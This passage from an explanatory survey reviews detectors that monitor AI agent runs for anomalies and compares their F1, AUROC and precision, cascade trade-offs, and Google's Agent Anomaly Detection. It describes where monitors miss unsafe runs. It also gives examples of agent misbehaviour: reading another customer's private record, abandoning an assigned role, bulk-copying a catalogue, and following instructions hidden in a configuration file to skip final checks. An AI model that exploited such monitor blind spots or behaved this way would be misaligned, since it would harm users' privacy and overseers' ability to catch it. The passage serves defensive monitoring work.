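This produced 31,742 anomalous runs, each paired with its original. People who checked 500 samples agreed with the type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%. The developers then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest:

| Model | F1 for detecting anomalies | Error correctly located |
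|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, without training | 0.70 | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 0.68 | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on manufactured anomalies | 0.82 | 54% |

Training helped far more than doubling the size of the model. But the detector may have learned to recognise how the anomalies were made. In every anomalous run, a language model rewrote the steps after the error, while the normal runs kept their original text. The test runs were made the same way, so a detector could score well on them by noticing a change in writing style partway through.

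*TrajAD* includes a harder test, in which the detector was trained on four of the five subject areas and tested on the fifth, simulated physical tasks. Its F1 of 0.83 almost matched that of a detector trained on all five, but it located only 38% of errors, compared with 53%. The similar F1 makes it unlikely that it simply memorised each subject's typical mistakes. The detector could still be recognising the language model's rewriting rather than the errors, because the same process made the anomalies in all five areas. A better control would have the language model rewrite the ends of normal runs without adding an error, then count how many the detector flags.

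In early experiments, models located about 71.5% of errors, but they often guessed the right step number without identifying what was wrong. The developers had preferred to insert errors in the middle of runs, which may have made their positions easier to guess. They responded by also requiring the model's description of the error to resemble the correct one.

Even if the detector did not rely on artificial features of the manufactured anomalies, its precision would be lower where anomalies are rarer, because half of its test runs were anomalous. Its precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 17%, so if 1% of runs were anomalous, only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. About a third of the manufactured anomalies are merely inefficient behaviour, such as an agent cleaning the same object twice.

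### References built from successful runs

Successful runs are easier to collect than unsafe ones, and an operator can often identify them from the outcome, such as a correctly changed booking. Naagarajan and Streif used them to build a reference for customer-service agents. Their detector records the agent's internal activations just before each action and calculates

z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖/√d,

where h is the list of d activations, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation over the successful runs. An ordinary step scores about 1, and a step whose activations are all three standard deviations from their means scores 3. The run's score is its highest z. The detector raises an alarm when this exceeds the level that 90% of successful runs stay below.

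Only 64 of the 660 test runs succeeded. The table shows how well different signals separated them from the failures.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated calls and repeated text | 0.670 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 |
| Embedding of the text | 0.551 |
| Verdict of a language-model judge | 0.433 |

Part of the advantage of activations comes from run length, and adjusting for it lowers their AUROC to 0.679. Activations were also more stable than text embeddings when the team changed which language model played the customer. Their AUROC rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810, while that of the text embedding fell from 0.805 to 0.547.

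Tuning on labelled failures barely improved detection in this study. It raised the AUROC of a combination of activations, text and tool errors from 0.859 with equal weights to 0.862. Labels made a large difference in MAADBench, probably because the failures were of a different type. Most of the agents in this study gave up early, which changes their activations in a consistent way, while many of MAADBench's errors were wrong answers in otherwise ordinary steps. The activation detector was also less accurate on wrong answers, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.81 on arithmetic problems.

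A successful run can also be unsafe. Naagarajan and Streif judged each run by the final state of the database. An agent could look up another customer's private record, then change the right booking, and the run would count as a success because reading a record does not change the database. The reference would then include the privacy violation as normal behaviour. Conversely, a new and safe way of completing a task may be far from the reference and set off an alarm.

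At a false-positive rate of 10%, precision was 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% failed. Both figures imply a recall of about 63%. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the scores to rank runs for human review. Users also have to rebuild the reference for a different agent, although as few as five successful runs gave stable results.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* uses successful runs for the narrower task of finding the faulty steps in a run already known to have failed. Its method, OAT, learned from about 80 successful runs how an agent's activations normally change from step to step. OAT's F1 was 0.435, compared with 0.411 for an Isolation Forest that scored each step separately and 0.181 for GPT-5. Modelling the sequence therefore improved only slightly on the forest, and most of OAT's advantage over GPT-5 came from having successful runs to compare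 with.

OAT did better on a second collection of failures, from teams of agents working on different tasks. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.584 for GPT-5. It took 16 milliseconds per run, or about a second including extracting activations, while GPT-5 took 38 seconds. But its tests contained only failed runs, so they don't measure how often it would raise false alarms. Its threshold allows it to flag about 20% of the steps in successful runs, which is reasonable for debugging a known failure but far too many for a live alarm.

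### Knowing the task

A task description lets a detector check whether an action serves the user's request. Matching each run to its task accounted for much of Trajectory Guard's improvement over detectors that saw only the steps.

Naagarajan and Streif's study shows that this information is not always enough. Its judge could read the customer's requests, which the other detectors did not use, but it called 99% of the runs failures and ranked them no better than chance. A run's success depended on the database, which the judge could not see, and successful and failed runs could end with the same polite hand-off to a human. A judge that could check the database might have done much better.

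### Rules and the order of tools

Rules can settle cases that frequencies cannot. In the earlier example of two companies with identical logs, a rule against sending financial records to outsiders would flag the invoices at one company and not at the other. A robotaxi can have a rule against passing a school bus with its stop arm out, even if other cars often do. But writing a complete set of rules is difficult, so *TraceAegis* extracts them from records of normal runs.

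*TraceAegis* first works out which tools normally come before others and which can be used in either order. It then splits each run into short sequences and uses a language model to summarise when each one is appropriate. For example, one of its test agents directs patients to hospital departments. Runs in which patients with knee or arm pain went to orthopaedics become a rule that links those symptoms to that department. A new run has to pass two checks. The first looks for tools used in an unfamiliar order, and the second looks for broken rules, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

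The developers tested this on the hospital agent and on one that handles purchasing requests. For each agent, they created 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs used tools in an unfamiliar order, and the other half used a familiar order but had inconsistent content. The table compares how language models judged the runs with and without the extracted rules.

| Model | Hospital, F1 alone | Hospital, F1 with rules | Purchasing, F1 alone | Purchasing, F1 with rules |
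|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The rules raised F1 in every case, but they can lead a weaker model to produce more false alarms. On the purchasing runs, Gemma's recall rose from 0.35 to 0.71 while its precision fell from 0.98 to 0.77. Bad rules can also be worse than none. When the developers skipped the step that splits runs into short sequences, the rules mixed up visits to different departments, and GPT-OSS's F1 on the hospital runs fell to 0.50, compared with 0.87 without rules.

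DeepSeek's published results for the hospital agent imply about 10 false alarms on 300 normal runs. If 1% of runs were abnormal, about 23% of DeepSeek's alarms would be correct. That is much better than the 5% calculated for *TrajAD*. However, the two tests used different agents and anomalies, and these agents followed fairly fixed procedures.

*TraceAegis* was also tested on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. In one attack, instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the final checks. The system caught 132 of 140 deliberately altered sequences. The paper reports this as 94.3% accuracy, but all 140 sequences were anomalous, so the figure is recall and doesn't measure false alarms.

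Extracted rules describe what an agent has done, which may differ from what it should do. If a new model checks a patient's allergies before recording symptoms, the unfamiliar order could set off an alarm even though it is safe. If the training runs include an unsafe order, *TraceAegis* learns to accept it. This is hard to correct because new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove old ones. Someone who knows the company's policy therefore needs to check the rules before using them.

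### Cascades

Checking every run with a large language model is expensive, so a common solution is a cascade, in which a cheap detector selects the runs that a language model or a person will examine. If the first stage catches a share R₁ of unsafe runs, and the second catches a share R₂ of those it receives, then

overall recall = R₁ × R₂.

Overall recall cannot exceed the first stage's recall, R₁, however good the second stage is. The stages' false-positive rates also multiply, which is why cascades can greatly improve precision.

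Suppose the perfect novelty detector from the earlier million-run example becomes the first stage. It flags 20,500 runs, including 500 of the 1,000 unsafe ones. A language model then examines them, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%:

| | Unsafe runs | Safe runs | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the novelty detector | 500 | 20,000 | 2.4% |
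| Also flagged by the language model | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |

Human reviewers now have 1,450 alarms to check instead of 20,500, which reduces their work from about 1,700 hours to 120. At 40 seconds a run, the language model needs about 230 hours of processing, compared with 11,000 if it examined every run. But the cascade misses 550 unsafe runs. The novelty detector discards 500 of these before the language model sees them, so even a perfect language model could not catch them.

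Lowering the first stage's threshold sends more runs to the second stage, but this helps only if the missed unsafe runs score higher than most safe ones. Here they don't, because they look routine. Operators can also send a random sample of unflagged runs to the second stage. A 1% sample would contain about 9,800 runs, five of them unsafe. Five is too few for catching them to prevent much harm, but it could show that the first stage is missing unsafe runs.

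Another option is to run two different checks side by side and raise an alarm if either fails. *TraceAegis* does this in effect, because a run with a familiar order of tools still has to pass a check on its content. With DeepSeek-V3, it caught 148 of the 150 abnormal hospital runs whose tool order was familiar. Most of these would probably have been missed if the content check had examined only runs flagged by the tool-order check. However, running both checks means that the content check has to examine far more runs, and the false alarms from both add up.

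### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google offers a commercial cascade. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the first layer uses fast statistical methods and small machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions. The second layer analyses the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with a written explanation, and the third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The threat categories include tool misuse, abuse of access rights, endless loops, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of computing resources. These categories give the later layers a definition of harm, which the first layer's statistics lack.

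*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in September that the system was in private preview and that a language model performs its in-depth analysis. In one example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls cause no errors and break no explicit rule, but they are unusual. The same sequence could come from a legitimate stock check or an attempt to copy the company's data.

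The system analyses logs separately from the running agent. This avoids slowing the agent down, but makes the system better suited to investigation and fast response than to blocking harmful actions. Operators have to record the agent's prompts and responses, which may contain sensitive information.

Each finding can include a confidence score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud describes as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. Its overview gives no recall or false-alarm rate, so operators cannot tell from it whether findings scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. The larger uncertainty is how many harmful sessions the first layer misses, since the second layer is designed to examine flagged sessions.

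Google also plans to let customers define anomalies for their own business, using written descriptions and fixed rules, and test these definitions on past traffic. A company could specify, for example, that only the stock-control team may retrieve the full catalogue. The test would show how many alarms the rule would have raised, but it could reveal missed violations only if someone had already found them in that traffic.
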